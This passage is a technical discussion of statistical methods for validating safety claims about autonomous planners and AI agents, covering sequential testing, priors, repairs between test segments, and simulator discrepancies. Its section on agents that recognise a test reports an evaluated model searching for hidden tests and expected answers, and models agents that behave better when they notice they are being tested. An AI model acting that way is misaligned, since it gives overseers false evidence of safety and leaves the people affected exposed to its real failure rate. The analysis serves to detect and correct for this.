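*Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues, July 2026) measures the effect of repeated looks by simulating clinical trials of up to 500 observations, with between 1 and 500 evenly spaced looks. The treatment counted as effective as soon as the posterior probability of a benefit exceeded 95%. The table shows how often that happened when the treatment had no effect. The vague prior allowed for very large effects, while the sceptical prior concentrated on effects near zero.

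| Looks | Vague prior, uncorrected | Sceptical prior, uncorrected | Vague prior, corrected | Maximum observations with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 500 |
| 10 | 17% | 2% | 5% | 669 |
| 100 | 31% | 3% | 5% | 775 |
| 500 | 40% | 4% | 5% | 840 |

With the vague prior, the uncorrected error rates matched those of an ordinary frequentist test. With the sceptical prior, error rates stayed low, but trials detected fewer treatments that worked. With a single look, they detected a modest benefit 61% of the time, compared with 80% under the vague prior. Pocock's correction raised the posterior threshold from 95% to 98.8% for ten looks and 99.7% for 500, and required a longer maximum trial to keep the detection rate at 80%. If the treatment worked, corrected trials were shortest on average with ten looks, at 393 observations.

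Massonnaud and colleagues also calculated a Bayesian measure, the odds that the treatment works given a positive trial result. They distinguished the investigator's prior, which determines when the trial stops, from the prior of a reviewer who judges the trial. When both held the same moderately sceptical prior, the odds fell from 332 to 1 with one look at the data to 22 to 1 with 500. They conclude that repeated looks affect Bayesian trials no less than frequentist ones. That slightly overstates the result, because a 95% threshold requires odds of only 19 to 1, and frequent looks removed most of the margin above that level without pushing the odds below it.

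A disagreement about priors is a bigger problem. When the investigator's prior was vague and the reviewer's was sceptical, the odds fell from 19 to 1 with one look at the data to 2.2 to 1 (a probability of 69%) with 500 looks. Tuning the trial to the investigator's own average error rate made this worse. With a moderately sceptical prior and a single look, a posterior probability of only 70% was enough to keep that average at 5%.

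Checking the results often also makes the reported posterior less informative. If the assessor checks after every run and stops once the posterior reaches 99%, the reported figure will always be just above 99%, because the threshold determines it.

### Why the prior weighs so much when nothing fails

With no failures, the likelihood is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is nearly flat for values of p far below 1/n. After 4,603 runs without a failure, it is almost the same for a planner that fails once in 100,000 runs as for one that fails once in ten million. The results rule out large values of p, and the prior determines how much probability the small ones receive. The table compares calculated figures for three priors.

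| Prior | Prior probability that p is below 0.001 | Clean runs for a 99% posterior | Runs if one fails | Chance that a borderline planner passes the clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 4,602 | 6,635 | 1.0% |
| Jeffreys, fixed length | 2.0% | 3,316 | 5,670 | 3.6% |
| Uniform in log p, from 0.000001 to 1 | 50% | about 1,890 | about 4,610 | 15% |

Statisticians have called all three priors uninformative, yet the third cuts the required testing by more than half. With the Jeffreys prior, the error rate exceeds the planner's budget even when the results are checked only once. If the assessor keeps testing after a first and a second failure, the false acceptance rate rises to 5.5%.

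The choice of prior matters less when there are more failures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how many miles automated cars would have to drive to support bounds on their rate of fatal accidents. With 43 deaths, the uniform prior required 6.40 billion miles and the Jeffreys prior 6.33 billion, a difference of about 1%. With one death and a stricter bound, the uniform prior required 21% more miles than the Jeffreys prior. In the planner's case, with no failures, the uniform prior requires 39% more runs.

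### The worst prior an assessor can justify

The worst-case analysis that Salako and Zhao applied to correlated tests is a form of *conservative Bayesian inference*. Zhao and colleagues use it for independent runs. The assessor might state, based on design reviews and earlier tests, that p is at most some engineering goal ε with probability θ. The method then uses the prior that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim, out of all the priors that fit this statement.

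When there are no failures and ε is below p0, the worst prior puts the whole probability θ at ε, because those planners are the least likely of the good ones to produce a clean record. It puts the rest just above p0, where bad planners are most likely to produce one. The confidence that p meets the bound is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)ⁿ].

For road testing, Zhao and colleagues set the bound at the human death rate that RAND used and the goal at a hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that their death rate is below the bound, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. RAND's classical calculation requires 275 million.

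The saving comes from the prior belief, since 69 million miles only raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. The planner's test is also shorter when the assessor starts out more confident. If the assessor is 90% sure that p, the planner's probability of failure per run, is at most 0.0001, then 2,663 independent runs without a failure give 99% confidence that p is at most 0.001. An assessor who is only 10% sure at the start needs 7,543 such runs. A planner with p equal to 0.001 has a 7% chance of completing 2,663 runs without a failure.

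A failure greatly increases the testing this method requires, because the worst prior can then place the good planners at the lowest failure probability the assessor considers possible, where a failure is least likely. If that probability is one in a million, the 90% assessor needs about 9,300 runs with one failure, compared with 2,663 with none. With 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' cars would need 78.9 billion miles, more than ten times as many as with the uniform prior.

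The worst prior can therefore change as results come in. The assessor still fixes the set of permitted priors beforehand and reports the lowest answer that any of them gives, which is different from picking a convenient prior after seeing results. But Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one quantity, such as confidence in a bound, can be too optimistic for another, such as the expected failure rate. With only these prior statements, no amount of testing can support a bound stricter than the engineering goal.

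### What a regulator can take from each

A 99% posterior alone does not guarantee that at most 1% of borderline planners will pass. A regulator who wants that guarantee needs either an exact plan with a known stopping rule or an anytime-valid test. Massonnaud and colleagues recommend keeping the type I error rate even for Bayesian trials, because assuming that a treatment has no effect is the most sceptical prior a reviewer could hold. The equivalent assumption for the planner is that p is exactly 0.001.

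Bayesian and frequentist analyses can use the same set of runs. The exact two-look plan accepts the safety claim after 5,296 runs with no failures or 6,963 runs with one. Under a uniform prior, this is equivalent to requiring a posterior probability of 99.5% at the first look and 99.2% at the second. A Bayesian who adopts those thresholds and checks the results only at those two looks stays within the error budget.

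Testers could also use a *Bayes factor*, the ratio of how well two hypotheses predict the results. If one hypothesis is that p is exactly 0.001 and the other spreads its prior only over smaller values, the Bayes factor is an e-value. Requiring it to reach 100 limits the probability of false acceptance to 1%, no matter when testing stops. With a uniform prior between 0 and 0.001, the planner passes after 6,471 clean runs, about 1,870 more than in the fixed test.

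A posterior is more useful to a regulator who must decide about one particular planner and has other evidence about it, such as the record of the team's earlier products. It can also be used when nobody can reconstruct the stopping rule, as long as the record of results is complete. Conservative Bayesian inference works best here if the regulator, rather than the developer, sets θ and ε, because a developer who chooses θ can halve the campaign by claiming more confidence in its design.

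## Repairing or updating the system between segments

The tests so far all assume that the planner stays the same throughout the campaign. But a developer who finds a collision usually repairs the fault that caused it. Every run before the repair tested a different build, so the developer has to decide what evidence those runs still provide about the new one.

### A failure in the reactor test

Littlewood and Wright met this problem in tests of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The reactor's owner volunteered to show the regulator that the software failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000, where a demand is a set of sensor readings that calls for a shutdown. The licence was based on other arguments, and the target was modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system without software. The owner's simulator would generate 5,000 representative demands,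 slightly more than the 4,603 needed, and the software had to handle all of them correctly.

The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, however good its overall results, so after a failed run the company would have to repair the fault and test again. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright object that this ignores the failure as well as the successful runs before it. Ignoring the successes seems cautious, but a failure within the first few runs suggests poor software or a poor development process, and repairing one fault doesn't remove that suspicion.

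Their alternative keeps a running total across versions. With a uniform prior, a 99% posterior requires 4,602 runs with no failures, 6,635 with one and 8,402 with two. The new version then has to complete

further clean runs = total required for the failures so far − runs completed so far.

| First failure occurs on run | Clean runs the repaired version needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
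| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

(For a failure on run 1,200, the paper prints 5,335 further runs, but 6,635 − 1,200 is 5,435.)

Repeating the original test is too lenient if the failure comes before run 2,033. For example, after a failure on run 1,000, another 4,602 clean runs would bring the posterior to only 97.6%. If the failure comes after run 2,033, a test based on the running total requires fewer further clean runs than the 4,602 in the original test.

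### If the repair does harm

The running total assumes that p stays the same through every repair. Littlewood and Wright give no credit for removing a fault, because a single fault may contribute very little to p. If a planner has 100 faults that each cause one failure in 100,000 runs, repairing one lowers p only from 0.001 to 0.00099.

But the same assumption excludes the possibility that a repair makes the software worse. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge this weakness, since a new fault could raise the failure probability by any amount. Suppose the first failure comes on run 4,602 and the repair leaves the planner with p = 0.001. The new version has a 13% chance of completing the 2,033 failure-free runs it needs, although the error budget is 1%. Those runs alone support the required bound at 87% confidence, and the rest of the confidence comes from runs of the version before the repair.

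Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule, which sets a target for future performance instead of a bound on p. For example, the probability that the next 46 runs are all clean must be at least 99%. If no run fails, this again takes 4,602 runs. With one failure the total rises to 9,229, so even a failure on run 4,602 would require another 4,627 clean runs.

The requirement grows faster because the average of the posterior, rather than its upper end, largely determines the chance of a clean future. After r failures in N runs, that average is

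(r + 1) / (N + 2).

One failure doubles the numerator, so the number of runs must double too. The stricter rule also gives some protection against harmful repairs, although its model does not include them. Each repaired version must complete more than 4,603 runs of its own without a failure, and an unacceptable version has less than a 1% chance of doing so.

### One error budget for all versions

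If the chance of a false pass is limited to 1% for each version, ten unacceptable versions together have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one pass, the same as ten attempts by an unchanged planner. The strict remedy is again to divide a single 1% limit, this time among the versions, and to discard all earlier runs.

Repeated halving of the share works here too, however many versions follow. Another series that never exceeds the budget gives version k the share

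1 / (k(k + 1)),

which is 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The table compares the two series for failure-free tests.

| Version | Clean runs with shares 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … | Clean runs with shares 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,296 | 5,296 |
| 2 | 6,394 | 5,989 |
| 3 | 7,087 | 6,682 |
| 5 | 8,003 | 8,067 |
| 10 | 9,301 | 11,531 |

Halving requires fewer clean runs than the other series for the second, third and fourth versions, and more from the fifth onwards. With the other series, the thousandth version would need only about 18,400 clean runs. The probability that any unacceptable version ever passes is at most 1%. This guarantee requires no assumption about the repairs, so it holds even if a version is much worse than the one before, but it does require new random scenarios for each version. Builds that the developer tests only to find faults don't use up any of this 1%, provided that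 the developer never counts a pass by one of them.

Discarding the old runs is unnecessary when a repair can affect only a small, known part of the operational distribution. Suppose the developer adds a rule for one unusual junction layout, which occurs in at most one scenario in 10,000, and both builds behave identically everywhere else. Then

p of the new build ≤ p of the old build + 0.0001.

If the developer planned a test of 7,374 runs with one failure allowed, and the old build failed once, the result supports a bound of 0.0009 on the old build's failure probability at 99% confidence. The new build therefore meets the bound of 0.001 at the same confidence, even if the new rule fails every time it acts. Retraining a neural network normally changes its behaviour everywhere, so this argument is of little use for a learned planner.

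### Updates tested on the deployed system's record

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method for robots and other machines that run a learned policy and receive updates indefinitely. Dejavu takes its safety evidence from the real operation of the policy already in use, and uses the simulator only to produce candidate replacements for that policy.

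The test uses importance sampling on actions instead of scenarios. Suppose a delivery robot takes a short cut past a staircase on 10% of its recorded trips, and the candidate would take it on 20%. Each accident on that short cut then counts double in the estimate for the candidate. Over a longer trip, the weight is the product of such ratios for every action. Dejavu proceeds as follows:

1. The developer trains a candidate in simulation, starting from the deployed policy, and freezes it.
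2. Dejavu reweights the recorded trips of the deployed policy and calculates an upper bound on the candidate's average cost, where cost measures unsafe events. The bound comes from a confidence sequence, so the developer can check it as often as new trips arrive.
3. If the bound falls to the permitted limit, the candidate replaces the deployed policy. Dejavu then empties the record and starts a new one with trips by the new policy.
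4. If the bound is still too high when the data allowance for the test runs out, Dejavu refuses the candidate. It keeps the record and uses it again for the next candidate. It can also refuse early if success looks unlikely.

Dejavu sets one lifetime error budget for all the updates and allocates it in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, giving one share to each deployed policy rather than to each test. Because several candidates may be tested on the same record, Dejavu divides the share among all the tests that might use the record before collecting any of the record.

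When a candidate passes, Dejavu reuses that test's part of the budget for later tests. This works because the guarantee concerns only whether an unsafe policy is ever deployed. If the candidate was safe, its test caused no error and that part of the budget is still available. If it was unsafe, the error has already happened, and later tests can't add another first error. In a long unbroken series of successful updates, each test therefore has about 65% of the budget, instead of a share that shrinks towards zero.

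The guarantee assumes that the initial policy is safe or has passed its own test, that trips are independent, that the environment does not change, and that costs and weights have known upper limits. Dejavu cuts off any weight above the limit, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. If no weights were cut off, the average weight should be exactly 1, but in the experiments it was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover those experiments.

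Tangri and Calliess tried Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that had to avoid hazards on the way to a goal, and an agent crossing a small frozen lake with icy tiles. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds and allowed a 10% chance that any deployed policy would exceed its cost limit, of which 2.5 percentage points were for the initial policy. They also simulated the "real" environments, and deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic.

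Dejavu stayed within its error limit in all three environments. An older method that also tests each update before deployment was safe too, but its policies hardly improved. A method that learned directly in the real environment earned the highest rewards but often broke the cost limits. A third alternative trained cautiously in simulation and deployed every result without a test. It stayed safe but earned less than Dejavu, and its level of caution had to be tuned separately for each real environment.

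Dejavu's guarantee holds even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator tends to produce candidates that need more real data to pass. Rare failures require a lot of real data in any case. With a 1% lifetime budget and the weight limit from the experiments, about 2.7, a first update to the planner would require about 32,600 real trips without a failure. Because that record contains no failures, the weights multiply only zeros, and the result depends on the assumption that the candidate can fail at most 2.7 times as often as the deployed planner. Dejavu also needs policies that vary their actions. If a planner always brakes in a given situation, its record has no data on what would happen if a new version swerved.

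### Believing that the new version is no worse

An assessor may have good reason to think an update did no harm, for instance because the developer changed one line of code and reviewed it carefully. In their study of automated cars, Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to pairs of failure rates, one before a change and one after it. The assessor states how likely the change is to have been for the better, and the method gives the lowest confidence consistent with that belief and the results of both versions.

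Any doubt about the change limits what the old runs can contribute. Suppose an assessor knew that the old planner never failed, but saw a 10% chance that the repair had raised p to just above 0.001. The new version would still need 2,397 clean runs for 99% confidence, and more testing of the old one could not reduce that number. If the assessor saw only a 1% chance, the new version would need no runs to reach the same confidence.

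The most recent example, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), considers a car whose software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer, which reduces the share of adverse scenarios from 14% to 9%. The assessor starts 80% sure that p is at most 0.0001 in each season, and 90% sure that it is no higher in summer than in winter. According to the paper, 200 clean summer runs and 1,000 clean winter runs together give at least 89.9% confidence that p is below 0.001 in summer, and the winter runs provide about as much evidence as 120 summer runs would.

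The 89.9% appears to be too high, because one prior that meets all the stated conditions gives only 84.7%. That prior includes a 10% chance that the car never fails in winter but just misses the required bound in summer, and clean winter runs make that possibility more likely. The benefit of old runs is therefore even smaller than the paper reports. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the software itself for future work.

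Conservative Bayesian methods can also penalize a failure very heavily. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They ask how many failure-free decisions would restore an assessor's 95% confidence in the monitor after it fails once.

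One of Salako and Muhammad's assessors can't regain confidence after a certain kind of error, however many successes follow. This assessor's prior beliefs allow for the possibility that an acceptable monitor almost never makes that kind of error, so when one occurs, the most pessimistic explanation is that the monitor is unacceptable. An assessor with evidence that each of the two kinds of error has some minimum probability can regain confidence, but may need about a thousand times as many error-free decisions as an analysis that ignores the kind of failure would require. A developer should therefore record what went wrong in each failed run as well as the number of failures. Salako and Muhammad restrict these results to the period between significant software updates. For evidence that spans an update, they refer to models like those Zhao and colleagues used.

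Another way to limit the risk of a new version is to release it in stages. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates a *confidence horizon*, which is how much more a system can operate before its probability of a mishap exceeds an agreed level. Operation without mishaps extends the horizon. With a uniform prior, for example, 4,602 runs without a mishap give 90% confidence that the next 511 will also have none. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference instead of a uniform prior.

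A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner. If the horizon is 1,000 trips, ten cars that each make one trip a day reach it in 100 days, and twenty cars reach it in 50. The calculation assumes that p stays constant, so it can't simply be continued after an update. Installing each new build in a few cars first limits the damage a bad build can do, but the people around those cars are exposed to it before anyone has evidence that it is safe.

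### Rerunning the scenarios that prompted the repair

After a repair, the developer will naturally rerun the scenarios that failed. This shows whether the repair fixed those failures, but it gives almost no information about p, because the developer designed the repair so that the system would pass those scenarios.

In an extreme case, a planner with p = 0.002 fails in nine of 4,603 scenarios, and the developer adds nine special rules, each recognising one of those nine scenarios. The planner now completes the same 4,603 scenarios without a failure, but its failure probability is still almost 0.002, so it would have about one chance in 10,000 of completing 4,603 new scenarios without a failure. The agent that clears out customer records could pass in the same way if the developer copied the exact wording of one legal hold into its instructions. The agent would respect that hold but might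 still ignore the next one.

Choosing among repairs has a similar effect, even if nobody looks at individual scenarios. Suppose a developer trains 100 candidate repairs and keeps any that completes a fixed list of 4,603 scenarios without a failure. If every candidate has a failure probability of p = 0.001 per scenario and the candidates fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

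Dejavu avoids this problem by requiring that nobody use the current record, or the results of tests on it, to train or choose a candidate, so it can use the record again after a refusal. Tangri and Calliess report that a predecessor of Dejavu reused data across refused candidates without a shared budget, so its chance of an unsafe deployment grew with the number of tests.

A simulation team can safely reuse a list of scenarios if an outside assessor keeps it hidden and reports only that a version has failed, not where or how soon. Until a version passes, the only answer the developer can receive is "failed", so the scenarios on the list can't influence the next version. With the shares 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, a single hidden list of 7,087 scenarios can serve three versions, which would otherwise need 18,777 new scenarios in total. Because these answers don't help the developer repair the planner,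 the team also needs a separate set of scenarios that it can study freely.

Drawing new scenarios is simpler, and in simulation it takes little more effort than repeating old ones. The developer can still rerun every scenario that failed earlier as an additional test. A failure may be grounds for rejecting the new version, but a pass can't count towards the 4,603 clean runs it needs, or the larger number that a shared budget requires.

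New scenarios from the same generator don't prevent the planner from adapting to the simulator. If simulated pedestrians never turn back halfway across a road, a long series of repairs may produce a planner that relies on this. It would pass the simulated tests with any random seed but could hit a real pedestrian who turned back.

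## Combining scenario classes, components and road tests

Some campaigns include segments that test different things. One segment may contain only night scenarios, another may test only the camera software, and a third may take place on a real road. The developer can't add up the runs and failures from such segments, but can often combine the results using a formula that links each segment to p.

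### Sharing runs among scenario classes

Suppose the developer divides the operational distribution into classes, such as motorways, junctions and car parks. Zhao and colleagues write the overall failure probability as a weighted sum,

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ,

where w is a class's share of real scenarios and the p beside it is the failure probability within that class.

The simplest plan gives each class the same share of the n runs as it has in real use. The chance of a clean campaign is then

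[(1 − p₁)^w₁ × (1 − p₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − pₘ)^wₘ]ⁿ.

The expression in brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the classes' success rates. It can't exceed the arithmetic mean with the same weights, which is 1 − p, so the chance of a campaign with no failures is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. An unacceptable planner is therefore no more likely to pass than with n random draws, and the failure-free test of 4,603 runs remains valid. Within each class, the scenarios must still occur at their real frequencies.

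A pass on the pooled test is weak evidence about any single class. With ten equally common classes and 461 failure-free runs in each, the overall failure probability p is below 0.001 at 99% confidence, but one class could still fail in almost 1% of its scenarios. The table gives the calculated number of runs needed for stronger claims.

| Claim, at 99% confidence | Clean runs per class | Total |
|---|---|---|
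| p is below 0.001, and each class makes up 10% of real use | 461 | 4,610 |
| p is below 0.001, and no class makes up more than 30% | 1,381 | 13,810 |
| Every class is below 0.001, and the planner passes only if all ten are clean | 4,603 | 46,030 |
| Ten separate claims of 0.001, all of them correct | 6,905 | 69,050 |

In the last row, the developer may announce a pass for one class even if another class fails, so the ten tests must split the 1% error budget, with 0.1% each. In the row above, the planner passes only if it completes every class without a failure, so each class can use the full 1%. A planner that is unacceptable in any class has at most a 1% chance of completing that class without a failure, and therefore at most a 1% chance of passing.

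### When the real frequencies are uncertain

The proof needs each class to have at least its real share of 4,603 runs. Extra runs in a class do no harm, but a shortage in one class weakens the whole claim. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate by how much. If no run fails, their upper bound is

p ≤ (largest value of w / n in any class) × ln(1 / alpha),

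where n is now the number of runs in that class. The bound assumes the worst case, in which all the failures belong to the class with the fewest runs for its real frequency. It is equivalent to discarding the surplus runs in every other class until the proportions match real use.

Suppose the developer of the record-clearing agent assumes that 1% of requests involve a legal hold, and tests about 46 of them in a campaign of 4,603 runs. If the real share is 3%, the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.003. Importance weights can't correct this if no run fails, because there are no failures to weight. The developer can add about 92 legal-hold requests before the campaign starts, and the bound of 0.001 then holds for any share from 1% to 3%. If the real share might also be below 1%, other requests could be more common than planned, so they need a few extra runs too.

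The bound is most sensitive to errors in the expected share of rare classes. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 clean tests support a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence, and one of the five classes has only six tests because it makes up 0.2% of expected use. If its real share is 10.2%, the exact bound rises to 0.040. Adding 300 tests to that class lowers the bound to 0.0022, and adding 300 to every class restores 0.001. For the original tests at the 10.2% share, an older formula by Ehrenberger gives a bound of about 0.006 (the paper prints 0.002), which is far too low.

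A developer who knows nothing about the frequencies has to show that every class is below 0.001, because otherwise some weights would put p at or above 0.001. This is the 46,030-run test in the table. Even rough traffic statistics can therefore save tens of thousands of runs.

### Testing components separately

A failure often needs two things to happen, such as an obstacle on the road and a perception system that misses it. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, estimate the two separately and multiply them:

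collisions per km = obstacles per km × probability of hitting an obstacle.

In their example, road statistics show fewer than one obstacle per 100 km, with an error probability of alpha₁. Perception tests show that the car misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000, with an error probability of alpha₂. Together, these two bounds support a claim of fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. The claim can be wrong only if at least one of them is wrong, so its error probability is at most alpha₁ + alpha₂. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 has adopted this method in an annex.

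The method needs less testing because both parts occur much more often than the collision. For a target of one collision per million km at 90% confidence, Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that 15,922 perception samples and about 26,500 km of road records would be enough. This assumes that the true rates are half their bounds and gives each part an 80% chance of success. For the same target, the distance formula in ISO 21448 would require 2.3 million km without a collision.

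The planner's requirement can be split in the same way. Suppose the planner can fail only when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and this happens in 20 of 2,000 recorded real scenarios. The 99.5% upper bound on the share of such scenarios is 1.7%, so the developer may use 2%. The planner then has to fail in fewer than 5% of them, and showing this at 99.5% confidence takes only 104 runs without a failure. As in multilevel splitting, the result does not cover failures that happen without the first step, such as one on an empty road.

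The trigger may also depend on the system under test. A planner that follows other cars closely meets more emergencies than a cautious one, so the developer can't always take the trigger rate from human driving. Betschinske and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with false emergency braking. A developer could use recordings from an older system to estimate how often a false collision warning leads to braking, but would have to show that the new system produces the same kinds of false warning.

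Separate tests are useful when the system is updated during a campaign. If the developer changes only the camera software, the obstacle statistics remain valid and only the perception tests need repeating.

### Redundancy and the independence trap

A car approaching an obstacle gets several camera frames in which to detect it. If the car has a one in ten chance of missing the obstacle in each frame and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in five consecutive frames is one in 100,000. But neighbouring frames look alike, and one patch of glare can hide the obstacle in all of them. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which five frames are no better than the best single one. When they want to prove a system unsafe, they instead treat the frames as independent, because that assumption favours the system.

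The ISO 21448 annex containing the method of Vaicenavicius and colleagues also lets developers set separate targets for redundant channels. Suppose the planner fails only if its camera and its radar both miss a pedestrian. If the misses are independent, each channel needs a miss probability below 0.0316 to keep the planner's failure probability below 0.001, because 0.0316 × 0.0316 is about 0.001. Showing this at 99.5% confidence for each channel takes 165 runs per channel without a miss.

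Suppose each channel misses 2% of the time, well within its target. If the misses are independent, p is 0.0004, but a correlation of only 0.05 between them raises p to about 0.0014, above the required bound. Separate tests can't detect this correlation. The developer could test both channels together and look for joint misses, but this takes the full 4,603 runs if independence isn't assumed. Betschinske and colleagues accept the redundancy argument only after an analysis of shared causes of failure, which usually requires detailed knowledge of the system's design.

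### From simulated failures to real ones

A simulator can always differ from the road. The planner's real failure probability is

p on the road = p in the simulator + discrepancy.

More simulated runs make the estimate of the first term more precise but do not change the discrepancy. Only road data or a better simulator can reduce uncertainty about the discrepancy.

Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called *risk estimation fidelity*. The developer chooses a tolerance and a confidence level, and the simulator qualifies if, with that confidence, the simulated and real estimates of the failure probability differ by less than the tolerance. In an invented example, 500 road scenarios contain 17 near misses (3.4%) and 2,000 simulated ones contain 45 (2.25%). With a tolerance of two percentage points, the confidence is 83%, so the simulator does not meet the required 95%.

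Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the figure to 91%, mainly because near misses happen to be more common in the second batch. If their rate had stayed at 2.25%, the figure would have risen only to 84%, and even unlimited simulated runs would have raised it only to about 85%. The simulator qualifies only after the developers improve it and its near-miss rate rises to 2.9%. They then run 50,000 scenarios and obtain a 95% interval of 2.69–2.98%, but this interval is only for the rate in the simulator, and the road rate could lie outside it.

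The procedure compares each improved simulator with the same 500 road scenarios, so it has the same weakness as testing one repair after another on a fixed list. Reserving some road data for a single final check would avoid this.

Rare failures are harder still, since a tolerance of two percentage points is twenty times the planner's required bound. Zhao and colleagues warn that a small road sample will usually contain no failures, so it may appear to confirm a simulator that also misses them. For example, a planner that fails on the road with probability 0.002 has a 37% chance of completing 500 road scenarios without a failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore also want evidence about the simulator's physical models and the quality of its development.

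### Dividing the effort between simulator and road

Böde, Büker and colleagues, in *Efficient Splitting of Test and Simulation Cases*, calculate the cheapest combination of virtual and physical tests. The virtual tests limit the failure probability in the simulator. The physical tests check that the simulator can reproduce each real drive and reach the same verdict on it. If no test of either kind goes wrong, then

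p on the road ≤ bound from virtual tests + bound from physical tests.

The reported savings of more than 90% over purely physical testing assume that physical tests cost €10 per km and virtual ones €0.10. The formula used can't produce such a saving for a single system with the same guarantee, because the physical tests must show that the simulator's error is below the required bound, which takes more driving than testing the system directly. The figure of several hundred million kilometres used for comparison comes from another study and must be higher than this guarantee requires.

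If a road test costs a hundred times as much as a simulated run and the two parts share the error budget equally, the cheapest way to divide the planner's testing is about 5,800 road tests and 58,300 simulated runs. Testing the planner directly on the road takes 4,603 tests. Dividing the testing becomes cheaper overall from the second planner onwards, because Böde and colleagues need to validate the simulator only once if its model of the environment doesn't depend on the system under test.

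However, their check is too weak to support a claim about p. It requires the simulator to be able to produce every drive seen on the road, but not to produce each one as often as it occurs. A simulator in which pedestrians turn back once in a billion runs could pass, even if real pedestrians do so every day. Böde and colleagues describe a stricter standard that requires equal frequencies, but they leave it out for simplicity.

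### When the road data lack detail

Road records are also an imperfect reference. When a safety monitor makes a car brake, nobody sees what would have happened if it had not braked. Salako and Muhammad explain that analysts have to reconstruct that outcome to decide whether the alarm was false, and that the answer depends on the model they use. An error in a simulator can therefore also affect the road data that developers use to check it.

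In their August 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad use "data fidelity" to mean how much detail operational records contain, rather than how realistic a simulator is. If there are no failures, records that don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers are no disadvantage, and all four of their analyses require the same number of decisions. Once failures occur, their type matters. For two failures of unknown type, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possibility (two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each) and reporting the lowest.

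### Simulator versions that change between segments

A new simulator version can change the discrepancy even if the planner stays the same. The developer can still pool segments from two versions by allowing for the larger of their discrepancies. If road tests show that neither version understates p by more than 0.0002, the pooled runs have to support a bound of 0.0008 in simulation rather than 0.001, which takes 5,755 clean runs instead of 4,603. The road tests also need their own share of the error budget, which raises the number further. Without such a limit on the discrepancy, the developer should count only the runs from the version whose results support the claim.

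Many companies replay recorded sensor data through each new software build. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this can replace new road tests if the replay is valid and only the software has changed. A camera with a different resolution or mounting position would have recorded different data, so the old recordings would not represent what the new car records.

### Agents that recognise a test

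With AI agents, the discrepancy can come from the system under test as well as from the simulator. An agent may notice that customer names look invented or that a request resembles a known test, and behave more carefully than it would in real use. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol searched for hidden tests and for the expected answers, so it appears to have acted on knowing that a script would score it.

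Suppose an agent recognises a share r of its tests and never fails in those. Then

measured p = (1 − r) × real p.

An agent that deletes protected records once in 100 real requests will do so only once in 1,000 tests if it recognises 90% of the tests and deletes nothing in those. A campaign of 4,603 clean runs then contains only about 460 informative ones, and supports a bound of 0.01 instead of 0.001. If the agent recognises every test, no number of clean runs is enough. A simulator check that succeeded with one agent may also fail with the next, which might recognise tests more easily.

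Developers can look for this effect by hiding some test requests in a copy of ordinary work and presenting others openly as tests. Serious failures are usually too rare for this comparison, but smaller lapses can reveal a difference. If an agent skips a required confirmation in 5% of 500 hidden tests and 1% of 500 open ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Finding no difference in small lapses is weaker evidence about serious failures, because the agent may be more alert when the stakes look high.

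Splitting a campaign can make the agent better at recognizing tests. If the developer trains the agent on failures from one segment, the agent may learn what the tests look like as well as how to handle legal holds. New requests from the same generator would not reveal this, so later segments need requests from another source, such as real customers' archived work.

### What the rules require

ISO 21448 requires tests to cover enough of the relevant scenarios, but Betschinske and colleagues note that it sets no confidence level. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving. The draft suggests that a level 3 system, which drives by itself but may ask a person to take over, needs about as much real-world test driving as a current level 2 system, which a driver supervises. This guidance addresses driving distance but doesn't limit false acceptance.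 Betschinske and colleagues conclude that no alternative they examined can fully replace road driving.

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted new rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft required manufacturers to show that track and road tests, as well as simulations, were credible.

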